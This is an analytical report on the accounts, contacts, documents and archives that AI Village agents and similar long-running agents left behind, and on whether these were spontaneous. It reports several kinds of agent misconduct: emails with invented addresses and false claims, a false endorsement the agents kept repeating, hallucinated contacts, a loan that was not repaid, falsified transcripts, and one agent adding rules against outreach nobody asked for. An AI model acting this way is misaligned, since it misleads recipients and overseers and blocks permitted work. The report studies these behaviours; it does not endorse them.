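# What language model agents have left behind in open-ended deployments: accounts, contacts, documents and code

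## What counts as a lasting trace, and what counts as spontaneous

A language model agent is a language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that runs in a loop, choosing an action, getting the result and choosing again. Companies and research groups have let such agents run for weeks or months, often with a computer, an email address and a loosely worded goal. The agents have sold merchandise, played video games, planned events and worked as personal assistants. They have also left things behind, including accounts, documents, websites, code and notes to later agents. People asked for only some of these things, and it is often hard to tell which.

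### How an agent works, and why it forgets

The model only takes in text and images and outputs text. The rest comes from the scaffold, the software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the cycle for the AI Village, a public experiment in which a group of agents share a chat and each have their own computer. The server sends the model a prompt that describes its situation, lists its tools, and includes the agent's notes to itself and the latest events. The model replies in a fixed format, choosing an available action such as clicking at specific coordinates, typing text or sending a message. The server carries out the action, takes a screenshot, and includes it in a new prompt to the model.

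Nothing in this loop changes the model itself. The agent can use only the parts of its past that are in the current prompt, and the prompt has to fit in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. A few hours of clicks and screenshots would fill it. The scaffold then has to cut something, usually by starting a new session with an empty window. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

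One remedy is a memory file, text that the agent writes for itself and the scaffold includes in its later prompts. In the Village, the scaffold encourages an agent every 40 actions to use a "consolidate" tool and record everything it wants to keep. The new note is added after the old ones, and a fresh session begins. When the file grows too long, the scaffold prompts the agent to shorten it. An agent can therefore lose a fact by leaving it out of a note or by cutting it when shortening the file. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stops noting that it has a Twitter account and never tweets again. The account still exists, but the agent has no way to know about it until another agent, an old project or a search of the Village's history brings it up.

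Other records reach the agent only when it opens them. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature that developers can switch on, describes a folder of files that Claude can create, read and edit across conversations. Their contents stay out of the prompt until Claude reads them, but the tool adds an instruction to check the folder before doing anything else. A Google document or a code repository comes with no such instruction, so if the agent didn't write the address in its notes, it can only find the document or repository again by chance.

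Operators also keep records. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design with an append-only log of everything that happened, stored outside the context window, so that the scaffold can fetch earlier parts of the log. Such a log may outlast everything the agent made. It is evidence about the agent's traces but doesn't count as one of them, because the agent did not make it.

### Accounts, artifacts and reuse

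Here, an account is an identity on a service, with credentials, that an agent can use again in a later session. An artifact is anything an agent makes that stays in place after the session ends, such as a document, website, program or post. Either is durable if people or agents can still reach it after the session in which an agent created it, whether or not that agent remembers it.

Only accounts that agents open themselves can be evidence of what agents seek out on their own. The Village's operators supply every agent with a Google account and an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code. Some agents then used the Google login to open their own accounts on Substack, Twitter and Printful, a merchandise service.

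An artifact can easily last without being reused, like a forgotten draft on Google Drive. Reuse means that a later session or another agent reads or runs the artifact and acts on it. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting state, makes reuse part of its definition of an always-on agent. An agent that wakes once a day counts as "always-on" if stored state shapes what it does, while an agent that runs around the clock but resets between requests does not. The survey calls state that an agent writes but never reads "inert".

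The two kinds of record also differ in what their reuse shows about the agent. Reuse is automatic when the scaffold pastes a memory file into every prompt. It is also built into Voyager, a Minecraft-playing agent whose designers made it store working code and call it again. But when an agent searches for a document it wrote three weeks earlier, the agent has started the reuse itself.

### Four grades of persistence

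Suppose an agent publishes a web page on GitHub, and the page is still up a month later. Whether the agent acted spontaneously depends on what happened before it published the page.

The simplest case is *ordered* persistence, where someone asked for that specific account or record. For example, one operator wrote "make yourself a website on GitHub", and the agent did. Much of the continuity that looks impressive is ordered. In Anthropic's method for long coding projects, as VentureBeat reports it, a first agent sets up the environment and later agents leave artifacts for the next session, so an agent that leaves a tidy handover file is following instructions.

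Now suppose the operator only said "sell T-shirts", and the agent put up a product page. The page's persistence is *task-serving*, because the operator didn't ask for a page but the shop is better off with one.

In a third version, the task doesn't need a page, but the scaffold includes a notes tool and a recommendation to keep a record of progress, and the agent publishes its progress notes on GitHub. This is *invited* persistence, meaning that no task needed the record but a tool, a prompt or an earlier assignment suggested keeping one. The invitation can be quite strong. When a developer switches on the memory tool, Anthropic's software automatically adds a prompt instructing the model to record its status, progress and thoughts, with the warning "Your context window might be reset at any moment". Someone who hadn't seen that prompt could mistake the resulting notes for an agent's worry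 about its own continuity. For developers who find the folder cluttered, the documentation also has an optional instruction not to create new files unless necessary, so how much an agent writes down depends partly on the developer's settings.

Finally, the agent may create the page without any task, prompt, tool or earlier assignment leading it to do so. This is *unprompted* persistence, the strict sense of "spontaneous". The word applies only to the deployment, so an unprompted act can still come from a habit the model picked up in training.

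The order of the questions matters, because a single trace often fits more than one description. Did anyone ask for this very thing? If not, did it help with the assigned task? If not, did anything in the agent's surroundings suggest keeping records? A trace is unprompted only if the answer to all three is no, and the third is the hardest to establish. Village agents keep their memory files when the operators set a new goal, so a habit from an old assignment can continue long after it ends.

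It can be hard to tell whether an agent's project was spontaneous. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*, a post by the Village's operators, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 built a "memory palace" of tens of thousands of rooms documenting events and conversations, and that it came up with the concept itself. The concept does seem to have been the agent's own, but the scaffold had been encouraging it every 40 actions to write down whatever it wanted to remember, so "invited" describes the project at least as well as "unprompted".

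### Whether the agent was allowed to

Whether an agent was asked to do something doesn't determine whether it was allowed to. An agent can keep an unprompted diary in its own folder without breaking any rule, but if a user tells it to open an account on a site that bans automated users, it breaks that site's rules by complying.

In the Village, two outreach emails with the same wording and goal can both serve the task while only one is permitted. Agents must get the operators' approval before they contact real people or post on websites meant for humans, except when they reply to people who wrote first or message AIs outside the Village. Whether an email was permitted also depends on its date. Agents became able to reach out to people on their own in autumn 2025, and the operators changed the prompts that winter to stop unsolicited outreach, after finding that agents tended to overrate how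 much their messages were worth to the recipients. An email sent before the change should not count as a violation of the later rule.

A trace can also remain after the permission for it has ended. Ding and colleagues point to stored credentials that still grant access long after the user meant them to lapse. They tracked six properties of stored state across 435 works. Authority, meaning who or what permits a piece of state to influence an action, came up least often, in 72 works.

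### Why it matters who asked

Interest in unrequested accounts and archives comes from an argument older than language model agents. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including drives to protect themselves and acquire resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) illustrated self-protection with chess: a machine whose goal is to play good chess should try to avoid being turned off, because it can't play once it is off. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent with a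 goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on survival itself. It also has a reason to acquire resources, since it can put them to almost any use.

Bostrom avoided the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People with very different aims have reason to file their tax returns, but they don't normally have a drive to do so. He also qualified his argument in ways that matter for present-day agents. He was writing mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, and he expected more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such reasons. An agent that cannot acquire resources easily may not find them worth the effort. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to keep one particular copy running, as long as its goals carry on.

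An account that outlives its session looks like a small resource, and a note to a successor looks like a small provision for carrying on. If agents with very different tasks keep producing such things unasked, that looks like evidence for the convergence thesis. If the operators ordered them, or the model was told in a tool's prompt to expect interruption, they mostly show that models follow instructions. Traces that serve the task are harder to interpret. Opening a shop account to sell shirts is instrumental reasoning, but of an ordinary kind, like buying a stamp to post a letter. Such accounts would bear on convergence only if they went beyond what the task needed or turned up across tasks that have little in common.

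### What kinds of evidence there are

Full logs with screenshots are the best record of who made what and when. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, published by the charity that runs the Village, holds about 1.14 million turns of computer use and some 165,000 memory entries, going back to April 2025. Its main gap is that AI Digest withholds the exact prompts, which are needed to tell whether agents were invited to leave something lasting or did so unprompted. A dated changelog of scaffold changes and a list of the goals fill part of the gap. Another check is whether an outsider asked for the trace, since any viewer could post in the agents' chat until August 2025 and strangers can still email them.

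Controlled runs are less realistic than open deployments, but they are better for judging spontaneity because the experimenters know the whole prompt and can remove the task. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) reports 18 runs without any task and attributes the agents' behaviour to training on human text, which it considers a more plausible explanation than genuine self-awareness. The scaffold in those runs included persistent memory, so notes saved there count at best as invited rather than spontaneous.

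Operators' own reports come next. Operators know the set-up better than anyone, but they choose what to report. Binksmith says that the Village team misses much of what happens and can surface only a fraction of it. In their post on the Hugging Face incident, the operators acknowledge that they matched observations to events in hindsight. Reports like these are good evidence that something happened but poor evidence of how often. Outside investigations help, but they also have limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined agents that used an unsanctioned message board in an OpenAI test. The investigators depended on OpenAI for access, handed much of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents", and found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

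Machine-written summaries are weaker evidence. The Village dataset has around 800 of them, written by a model that could not see inside the agents' computer sessions. AI Digest warns that they contain inaccuracies and should be treated as secondary sources.

The agents' own statements are the weakest evidence. *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, by Tekofsky, describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported having Instagram and Google landing pages for its online store until a fan pointed out that neither existed. OpenAI's o3 got stuck while signing up for Twitter and proposed a made-up handle and password as placeholders. After an agent has compressed its notes a few times, the warning that such details are fake can drop out while the details stay. Tekofsky compared the Village's models and found that o3 did this a lot. An account that appears only in an agent's memory file may therefore never have existed.

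## The AI Village: accounts and contacts

Sage, the non-profit behind AI Digest, started the AI Village in April 2025. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had proposed giving 100 agents a computer each, letting each pursue its own goal, and streaming the whole thing. Sage tried the idea with four agents for two hours a day. Their shared goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could.

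The Village has grown a lot since then. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents' running time rose from two hours each weekday to three in July 2025 and four in October. *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident* reports that by August 2026 the main Village had 27 agents, each running a different model, and a side Village open to humans had 11 more. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer who followed the daily runs, puts the working day at eight hours.

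In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky counts 16 goals between April and December 2025, each taking 20 to 80 hours. By June 2026 a new goal usually arrived every Monday. The operators post it in the group chat and put a reminder in every agent's prompt. According to Binksmith, they mostly don't intervene after that, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week. In some weeks the operators tell the agents to choose a goal, and these weeks are the most useful for judging spontaneity. From July to early November 2026 the operators instead gave each agent its own quantity to maximise, such as newsletter subscribers or play money on a prediction market.

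Binksmith says viewers could write in the chat until August 2025, but Tekofsky says their access ended midway through a merchandise competition that finished in mid-July.

Each agent has its own Linux computer, although the first group didn't realise until Day 35 that they weren't all sharing one. Agents rely on a memory file for continuity. The operators set a minimum length for each rewrite of the file so that an agent can't discard nearly everything at once, and a retired agent can return with its memory intact. Kozobarich observes that uncertainty tends to disappear from the file. An agent inherits the conclusion that it checked something, without the doubts it had at the time. A working login, a guess at a login and a plan to sign up can therefore end up looking the same.

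### What the operators supplied

Every agent gets a Google account, which includes Gmail. The GitHub accounts belong to a shared Village organisation, which also holds an access token for Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company. The agents can use the token to put websites with databases online. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so the operators wrote it a script for using Gmail from the command line.

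The operators supplied the GitHub account claude-sonnet-45, and the agents used it to share contact information with outsiders. In April 2026 its public profile showed a copy of a Village project that gives outside agents machine-readable information on how to find the Village and interact with it.

A Google account also makes it easier for an agent to open accounts on other websites, because many have a "Sign in with Google" button. An agent that uses it doesn't need to invent and remember a password.

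### What the agents opened themselves

In the first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a campaign on the donation site JustGiving and opened a Twitter account, where it tweeted actively. The agents divided the other platforms among themselves. OpenAI's o1 took Reddit and began collecting upvotes on comments so that it could later post in the relevant forums. Nobody had asked for these accounts by name, but they are task-serving because raising money online is hard without them. The same agents also tried to set up an OnlyFans page, which Tekofsky says was inspired by humans in the chat.

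The later accounts closely match the agents' goals. Some agents joined Printful, which had an obvious use in the merchandise competition. Claude Opus 4 had an account with Typeform, which the agents used to survey people. In October 2025 the operators told each agent to build a personal website, and five agents put theirs online through Netlify, a hosting service they chose themselves.

The agents were explicitly told to open the Substack accounts, as the goal for 17 November 2025 named the platform (AI Digest, *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere*, 2025). The assigned goals also named the platforms for two accounts from 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to maximise play money on the prediction market Manifold, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was told to maximise followers on delve.town.

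AI Digest's summaries of the free-choice weeks in 2025 mention stories, games, a newsletter and data projects, but no newly opened accounts. This is only weak evidence that agents don't tend to collect accounts, because a model wrote the summaries, each covers about a week in a sentence or two, and they could easily omit an inconspicuous sign-up. Still, a strong tendency should have shown up in the weeks when agents had no assignment.

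One agent did use an account far more than any task could need. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) describes Claude Opus joining ClawPrint, a small blogging platform where agents write for other agents. The platform had 37 writers, but Opus wrote 187,270 of its 187,460 comments. This was excessive, but it hardly resembles resource acquisition, because the agent gained almost nothing it could use later and almost nobody else was there to read the comments.

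### What kept them out

Early agents often failed at sign-up pages, so their short list of accounts is not evidence of a lack of interest. Some of the obstacles were deliberate defenses against bots. Reddit suspended o1 as a bot before it had collected enough upvotes to post. The Claude models declined to tick the box labelled "I am not a robot", which was honest but ended the sign-up. In September 2025, CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, blocked part of the agents' effort to recruit participants for an experiment.

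The agents caused other obstacles themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent most of two weeks failing to list a product in its shop because it kept clicking in the wrong place. *I'm Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, an account in the agent's own voice, says that a bug in Firefox's password manager completely blocked the sign-up form, but the human editor added a note that the password manager did not cause the problem.

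More capable agents still had trouble posting on some sites. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and LessWrong, two discussion sites for humans, and found that its writing didn't pass as human. GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, couldn't post to Substack, so Claude Opus 4.5 published for it. One account can therefore contain work by several agents, so the number of accounts understates how many agents can publish. By the 2026 fundraiser, Kozobarich also saw agents hesitate to create social media accounts at all.

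### What became of the accounts

Three of the ten Substacks soon went quiet. When Davis (2025) checked them ten days into the goal for *The Best Lack All Conviction*, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 had published nothing since the third. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude Opus and Sonnet models had each published a post that day. Much of the Village was debugging a code repository left over from an earlier goal, apparently following o3's lead.

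Claude Opus 4.5's Substack lasted, and its growth was fairly clearly prompted. The agent created the account on instruction in November 2025 and was told to maximise its subscribers from July 2026. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, the Substack gained 98 subscribers in its first week, had 106 when Tekofsky reviewed the year, and had roughly 2,100 at the end of the maximisation goal. A model wrote that page's summary, so the details may be off.

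Twitter accounts fared worse. AI Digest's *Holiday* reports that in a free-choice period in June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro accidentally tweeted its own password while looking for technical support, and Twitter suspended its account. Binksmith gives the example of an agent that stopped noting its Twitter account and never tweeted again. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained hundreds of followers in the 2025 fundraiser, whereas GPT-5.4 gained barely ten a year later.

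An agent can also wrongly conclude that it has lost something. Gemini 2.5 Pro twice raised a false alarm that all its repositories on GitLab, another code-hosting site, had vanished. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* attributes this to the agent misreading the output of a command that lists them. A record based only on the agent's account would have included a mass deletion that didn't happen.

The agents' accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, were openly automated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself there as one of a group of AI agents raising money for Doctors Without Borders. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), whose username includes "(bot)", posted two updates as the total rose from $65 to $115. Readers voted both below zero despite the label.

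### Real contacts and imagined ones

The best-known contact list in the Village is one that o3 hallucinated in spring 2025, when the goal was to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. The list supposedly named 93 people to invite. The other agents accepted that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. The event did take place in Dolores Park, San Francisco, with a good deal of help from humans in the chat, and Tekofsky counts 23 people there. Around the same time, o3 insisted that it had a phone and could call venues. Earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had drafted a thank-you email to the charity's donors using an invented address, and a human had to explain why debugging would not help.

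The 39 participants in the agents' experiment were real people. The operators had told the agents to design, run and write up a study with human subjects, which required contacting people, but left the agents to find them. The agents had aimed for 126 participants, and according to AI Digest's summary, they discovered afterwards that they had never put the experimental conditions in place. The operators had to step in to keep the agents from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics board approval.

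Subscribers were easier to reach because they had signed up and could write first, but the agents had trouble keeping track of which contact belonged to which agent. Davis left a comment on Opus 4.5's blog asking whether a chatbot trained to follow instructions might be too gullible for long tasks, and Opus 4.5 replied. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mistook the comment for one on its own blog, couldn't find it there, and announced that it didn't seem to exist. Opus 4.5 accepted this, decided it had hallucinated its reply, and wrote another before seeing both replies on the page. Meanwhile, Claude Opus 4.1 had written a post answering the question as though Davis had asked it. Substack had stored the comment throughout, even as the agents lost track of it.

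A stranger could also get text into an agent's long-term memory. One reader sent Opus 4.5 a couplet by Yeats and said it was vital to remember it, and the agent saved the lines in its memory file under a heading marked critical. Someone who saw the note but not the reader's message might well think the agent had developed an interest in poetry on its own.

The "Global Data Mosaic" is one of two projects that come closer to unrequested outreach. The agents planned it during a free-choice period in August 2025, and it would have had people around the world collect environmental data and bury time capsules. Nobody assigned the project, but Kozobarich reports that the agents had just received a tool for asking humans to do physical tasks and had been encouraged to think about how to use it, so the project was invited. The agents spent two days trying and failing to share a working link to the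 project's form.

The other is a text that Gemini 2.5 Pro published in 2025, titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help". The agent had believed for two weeks that it was trapped, but it was in fact misclicking. This seems to have happened during the merchandise competition, so getting unstuck would have helped the agent sell shirts, and the plea served its task despite the tone. The Village's prompts also give agents a helpdesk address, so asking humans for help is part of the set-up. It is harder to explain in this way why the agent addressed the general public.

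### From 300 emails to a thank-you note

The operators say in their post on the Hugging Face incident that before autumn 2025, agents contacted humans only when a goal required it, and were usually too inept to succeed. That changed in October and November, when four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. The first batch promoted a benefits eligibility checker that the models had built under the goal "reduce global poverty as much as you can". The second promoted a daily puzzle game that they were supposed to make popular.

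Tekofsky found that the agents had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the messages contained false claims. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each sent seven emails in the same period and o3 sent none, which suggests that the high volume was a habit of the Claude models rather than a result of the goals. No one had told the agents to send the emails, but the agents treated them as part of their tasks.

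Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it sent two separate rejections. AI Digest's machine-written summary of the same goal mistakenly records no replies, so those summaries aren't fully reliable. Sonnet 4.5 described one of the rejections as "social proof" because the charity had at least engaged with the message. Opus 4.1's memory file then held both its own correct note of a rejection and Sonnet's claim, and Opus later wrote in emails that the charity had validated the tool and was deploying it globally. This false endorsement stayed in memory, and the agents used it repeatedly.

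The email that led to a rule was accurate and polite. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness, and Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank well-known programmers. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs what happened from the data behind the Village's replay page. The agent found an email address for Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, by adding ".patch" to the web address of a change on GitHub, which reveals the author's email. It typed the address into Gmail in the first session, added the subject line in the second, and added the text in the third. After each of these sessions, it posted a recap of what was still missing and started another. It sent the email in the fourth session, about six minutes after the first recap, and confirmed this by checking that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages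 to 59.

Because of that last check, this contact is far better documented than the 93-person list. Opus 4.5 had already reported sending similar notes that morning to Anders Hejlsberg, who created C#, and Guido van Rossum, who created Python. GPT-5.2 thanked a non-profit that teaches programming to researchers.

Pike was furious and said so publicly. By the test of who asked, the email is task-serving, because the operators had asked for kindness. But the agents chose the form, the recipients and, in Pike's case, a rather intrusive way of finding the address. The email also broke no Village rule at the time. Binksmith told Willison that the operators had added the instruction against unsolicited email to the prompt only afterwards, and that they should probably have done so when the agents began emailing charities.

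### The approval rule

By June 2026 the operators had replaced the ban with a requirement that agents ask first. An agent enters the recipient and the content of the message in a tool called "request outreach approval", and the operators approve or refuse it based on whether it would provide substantial value to the recipient.

This comes close to the human review Willison had asked for before an agent takes up a stranger's time. After a refusal, the agent only gets a prompt telling it not to go ahead, and nothing physically stops it from doing so. Willison had first thought that the operators should cut off the agents' Google accounts, but then realised that an agent with a browser could register a free email account elsewhere. As long as agents have open internet access, restraining them depends partly on their following instructions.

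The rule exempts messages to AIs outside the Village, and this exemption coincided with a change in whom the agents addressed. In the 2026 fundraiser, they directed most of their promotion at other agents and raised $510, compared with about $2,000 the year before. The rule probably isn't the main reason for the drop. Tekofsky attributes it mostly to humans being less excited to follow along, partly because they could no longer join the chat. The agents had also just spent a week interacting with outside agents, and that earlier assignment continued to shape whom they contacted during the fundraiser.

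Some agents then restricted themselves more than the rule required. In summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna filled its memory with its own rules against messaging or bothering anyone, although its assigned goal was outreach to other AI agents. Other agents had to be told again. AI Digest's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reproduces that agent's memory file, which quotes a 3 November message from staff asking it not to post on Twitter or contact people after a run of repetitive tweets. The agent's assignment at the time concerned followers on delve.town, where it had 63.

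### A loan, and a few lasting acquaintances

The most consequential contacts of 2026 came through Opus 4.6's Manifold account. The agent started with 500 mana, the site's play money, and accepted a loan of 5,000 through Opus 4.5. According to AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, someone then stole the agent's access token from an unprotected file and took 1,765 mana, which was later returned. The agent had promised to repay the loan, but it now refused and bet that it wouldn't repay.

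floomf2653, in *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, a reader's account with links to the recordings, traces the change hour by hour. On the morning of 6 August Opus 4.6 was still considering selling at a loss because the deadline was near. The theft came in the early afternoon. GLM-5.2, which had the job of looking after the agents' wellbeing, soon described the people asking for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. About half an hour later Opus 4.6 changed a line in its memory file so that it would ignore all pressure over the loan. The next day Opus 4.5 opened an old Substack conversation with one of the Manifold users, found messages that it didn't remember writing, and suspected that someone had impersonated it. It had written them itself.

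The reader argues that GLM-5.2's warning led to the refusal. The warning did come first, but that doesn't show that Opus 4.6 would have paid without it. The operators had told Opus 4.6 to maximise its mana, and it gave that goal as its reason for keeping the money. Because mana was its final goal, the refusal is poor evidence for Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents with other goals would also acquire resources.

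A few contacts have become more like acquaintances. Opus 4.5 kept up slow, serious exchanges with several readers of its Substack, and later acknowledged that it had published one reader's name without asking. Gemini 2.5 Pro's memory file in November 2026 listed a human artist called Nervli as a key collaborator and "technical spotter", next to the Claude model that published Gemini's fiction. People like these helped the agents with their assignments, which were a newsletter for Opus 4.5 and a web serial for Gemini. The memory file carries over from goal to goal, so Nervli was still in it after the serial had ended and Gemini had moved on to a census of the world's AI agents.

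## The AI Village: documents, websites and archives

The Village's agents opened few accounts, but they have produced a very large number of documents and web pages, most of them for assigned goals. In the free-choice weeks nobody specified a product, so those weeks are better evidence of what agents make unasked. AI Digest has published the operators' opening messages for several of those weeks word for word. The evidence for what the agents did next is weaker, because most of it comes from machine-written summaries.

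### What the agents made to order

In October 2025 the operators told each agent to build a personal website. The agent named on a site may not have built it. AI Digest reports that Grok 4, a model from xAI, spent days failing to operate the interface, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and deployed Grok's site from scratch.

A week later the agents began a benefits eligibility checker. It served the operators' goal of reducing global poverty, though the operators had not mentioned a tool. Kozobarich found that the agents kept exaggerating the false endorsement from Heifer International. By the end of the campaign they were telling people that the charity was using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries and had cut its screening time by 90%.

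At the end of December the operators asked the agents for a digital museum of 2025. According to AI Digest's *Create a digital museum of 2025*, the agents began by researching the Village's own history, and on the third day an operator suggested covering other events from that year. The agents then added exhibits on sport, climate, health care and other subjects, and finished with at least 52 exhibits. Only six appeared on the museum's public front page. Another 35 were eligible for it but were only listed in a backlog file.

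AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* describes how the agents came to build a knowledge base about the Village a week after the museum. The operators had the agents elect a leader to set the goal, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won. It first chose a text-based game and then the knowledge base, for which the group wrote 40 entries about the previous 16 days. Most of the group was following an order, although it came from another agent. DeepSeek's own choice is harder to classify, because the operators had asked it for a goal without mentioning records, but the agents had recently been assigned to build a museum.

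### The free-choice weeks of 2025

AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that during the August week, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote an eight-article newsletter about AI and Claude Opus 4 mostly played the number puzzle 2048. Gemini 2.5 Pro compiled "State of the Platform" reports on supposed software bugs, many of which were probably its own misclicks. OpenAI's o3 spent days looking for a spreadsheet called the "Environment Matrix". When the operators replied that the sheet had never existed, o3 created a new one, labelled it "Reconstructed", and asked the other agents to help fill it in from memory. Anyone who later found that file without seeing the operators' reply would have taken it for a copy of a lost original.

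In October the operators let the agents do anything they liked, with two exceptions. Their opening message, reproduced in AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025), asked the agents to avoid creating documents or spreadsheets, since "we’ve seen you do a lot of this lately", and to stop reporting bugs that weren't real. The request about documents had some effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made six pieces of generative art and o3 worked on a bot to fetch NASA's astronomy picture of the day, but Claude Opus 4.1 still wrote an AI ethics framework and then a retrospective on the Village's first 190 days.

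That retrospective is the best candidate for unprompted persistence in these weeks. Nobody asked for it, no task needed it, and the operators had asked for something else. But the agents had spent months on goals that involved plans and reports, and the scaffold was prompting them to write notes every 40 actions. They may have written the retrospective out of a habit formed in either way, in which case it would count as invited. The published record can't rule this out.

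In December the operators asked the agents only for something entirely new, and made clearing the email inbox optional. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) lists an activity dashboard by DeepSeek-V3.2, philosophical correspondence by two Claude models, and an 11,000-word "Memory Management Protocol". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro went back to cataloguing bugs, in an "Atlas of Friction", until an operator told them that their own wrong inputs caused most of the trouble. Gemini 3 Pro then wrote a guide whose laws included "The environment is stable. We are clumsy."

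In the 2025 weeks, the agents made games, art, letters and tools as well as records, and the mix changed when the operators asked for something different. These weeks don't show that the agents consistently tended to archive, but the agents did keep returning to the Village itself as a subject.

### February 2026

The next free-choice week began on 16 February 2026, Day 321 of the Village, and the agents spent much of it documenting the previous 320 days. AI Digest has published two summaries of the week, one by Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Pick your own goal* (2026), and another by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both models had agents in the Village at the time, so each summary partly covers its own model's work.

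On the first day, one agent said its goal was to build an "AI Village Time Capsule", an archive of what the agents had done and how they had worked together. Others joined in, and by the end of the day the archive held more than 50 documents. A second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, which ran in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, contributed over 20 of them with a program it called the Village History Analyzer.

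Claude Opus 4.6 built the Village Operations Handbook, a guide to the Village's tools, governance and communication habits, with instructions for outsiders who want to set up their own village. The handbook grew from 7 sections to about 46 in one day, reaching roughly 16,500 lines.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 joined the Village on 18 February. It wrote a guide to its first day and then began a numbered series of essays on how groups of agents go wrong. "The Forgetting Problem", number 30, is about knowledge the Village generates and then loses because nothing indexes it. By the end of the next day there were 52 essays. In the last one, Sonnet 4.6 tried to draw the series together and admitted that it was "synthesizing a series I mostly haven't read."

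The event log was the most collaborative project. Opus 4.6 started it as a structured file of notable events, and about a dozen agents then searched old transcripts in parallel and added what they found. To avoid overwriting one another, they announced in the chat which entry numbers they were taking. By the end of the week, the log had 487 entries. At first, the agents had marked 84% of the dates as approximate, and some fell in January 2025, before the Village existed. Sonnet 4.6 fixed most of them with a formula that counts calendar days from 2 April 2025. The formula is sound, since it matches the dates on messages the operators posted on Days 321, 391 and 419, but GPT-5.2 soon found 34 entries that were still wrong.

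Opus 4.6 also turned the log into an interactive timeline, the Village Chronicle. A collaboration graph, also based on the log, showed which agents had worked together. GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 4.6 made a directory of the Village's 36 websites, 35 of which were online at the end of the week.

The two summaries agree on the final number of log entries but differ on how the agents got there.

| | Summary by Sonnet 4.5 | Summary by Sonnet 4.6 |
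|---|---|---|
| Essays written on 19 February | 52 | 52 in the introduction, 28 in the main text |
| Log entries on the morning of 19 February | 276 | not given |
| Log entries at the end of 19 February | 413 | 93 |
| Log entries on the morning of 20 February | not given | 276 |
| Maker of the collaboration graph | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |

The figure of 52 essays in one day is almost certainly wrong. AI Digest's *Claude Sonnet 4.6* gives 52 as the total after two days, and according to both summaries, Sonnet 4.6 wrote 24 essays on 18 February, which leaves 28 for the following day. Neither version of the log's history makes sense. In the Sonnet 4.5 version, the log starts with 55 entries on a day when it already had 276 in the morning. In the Sonnet 4.6 version, it gains 183 entries overnight, while the Village was closed.

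### Was it spontaneous?

Nobody asked the agents for a handbook, a log or a time capsule, and they have no assigned task in a free-choice week. Something may still have suggested these documents, and the operators' opening message is the natural place to look.

That message also announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would retire later that week because Anthropic was withdrawing the model. According to the message, the agent had been in the Village longest, with 928 hours over 293 days. Eight agents responded with farewell messages, essays on AI retirement, handbook sections on succession and a repository of lessons from those 293 days. The announcement clearly prompted this work, and it may also have prompted the time capsule, which an agent proposed the same day.

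The operators also urged the agents "not to sleep, wait, or monitor" and to keep performing actions. An agent following this instruction can always write another essay or log entry, so the instruction probably accounts for much of the volume of writing.

The agents' memory files could also still hold notes on two earlier assignments, the museum and the knowledge base, which had ended six and five weeks before. Every agent already had a GitHub account and a tool for searching the Village's past. Binksmith says the operators regard the agents' strategies since the chat closed to viewers as "probably their own invention", with the caveat that the agents browse the web and receive email. Opus 4.5 wrote one February publication, "A Call for Village Formats", with Mark Carrigan, a researcher at the University of Manchester.

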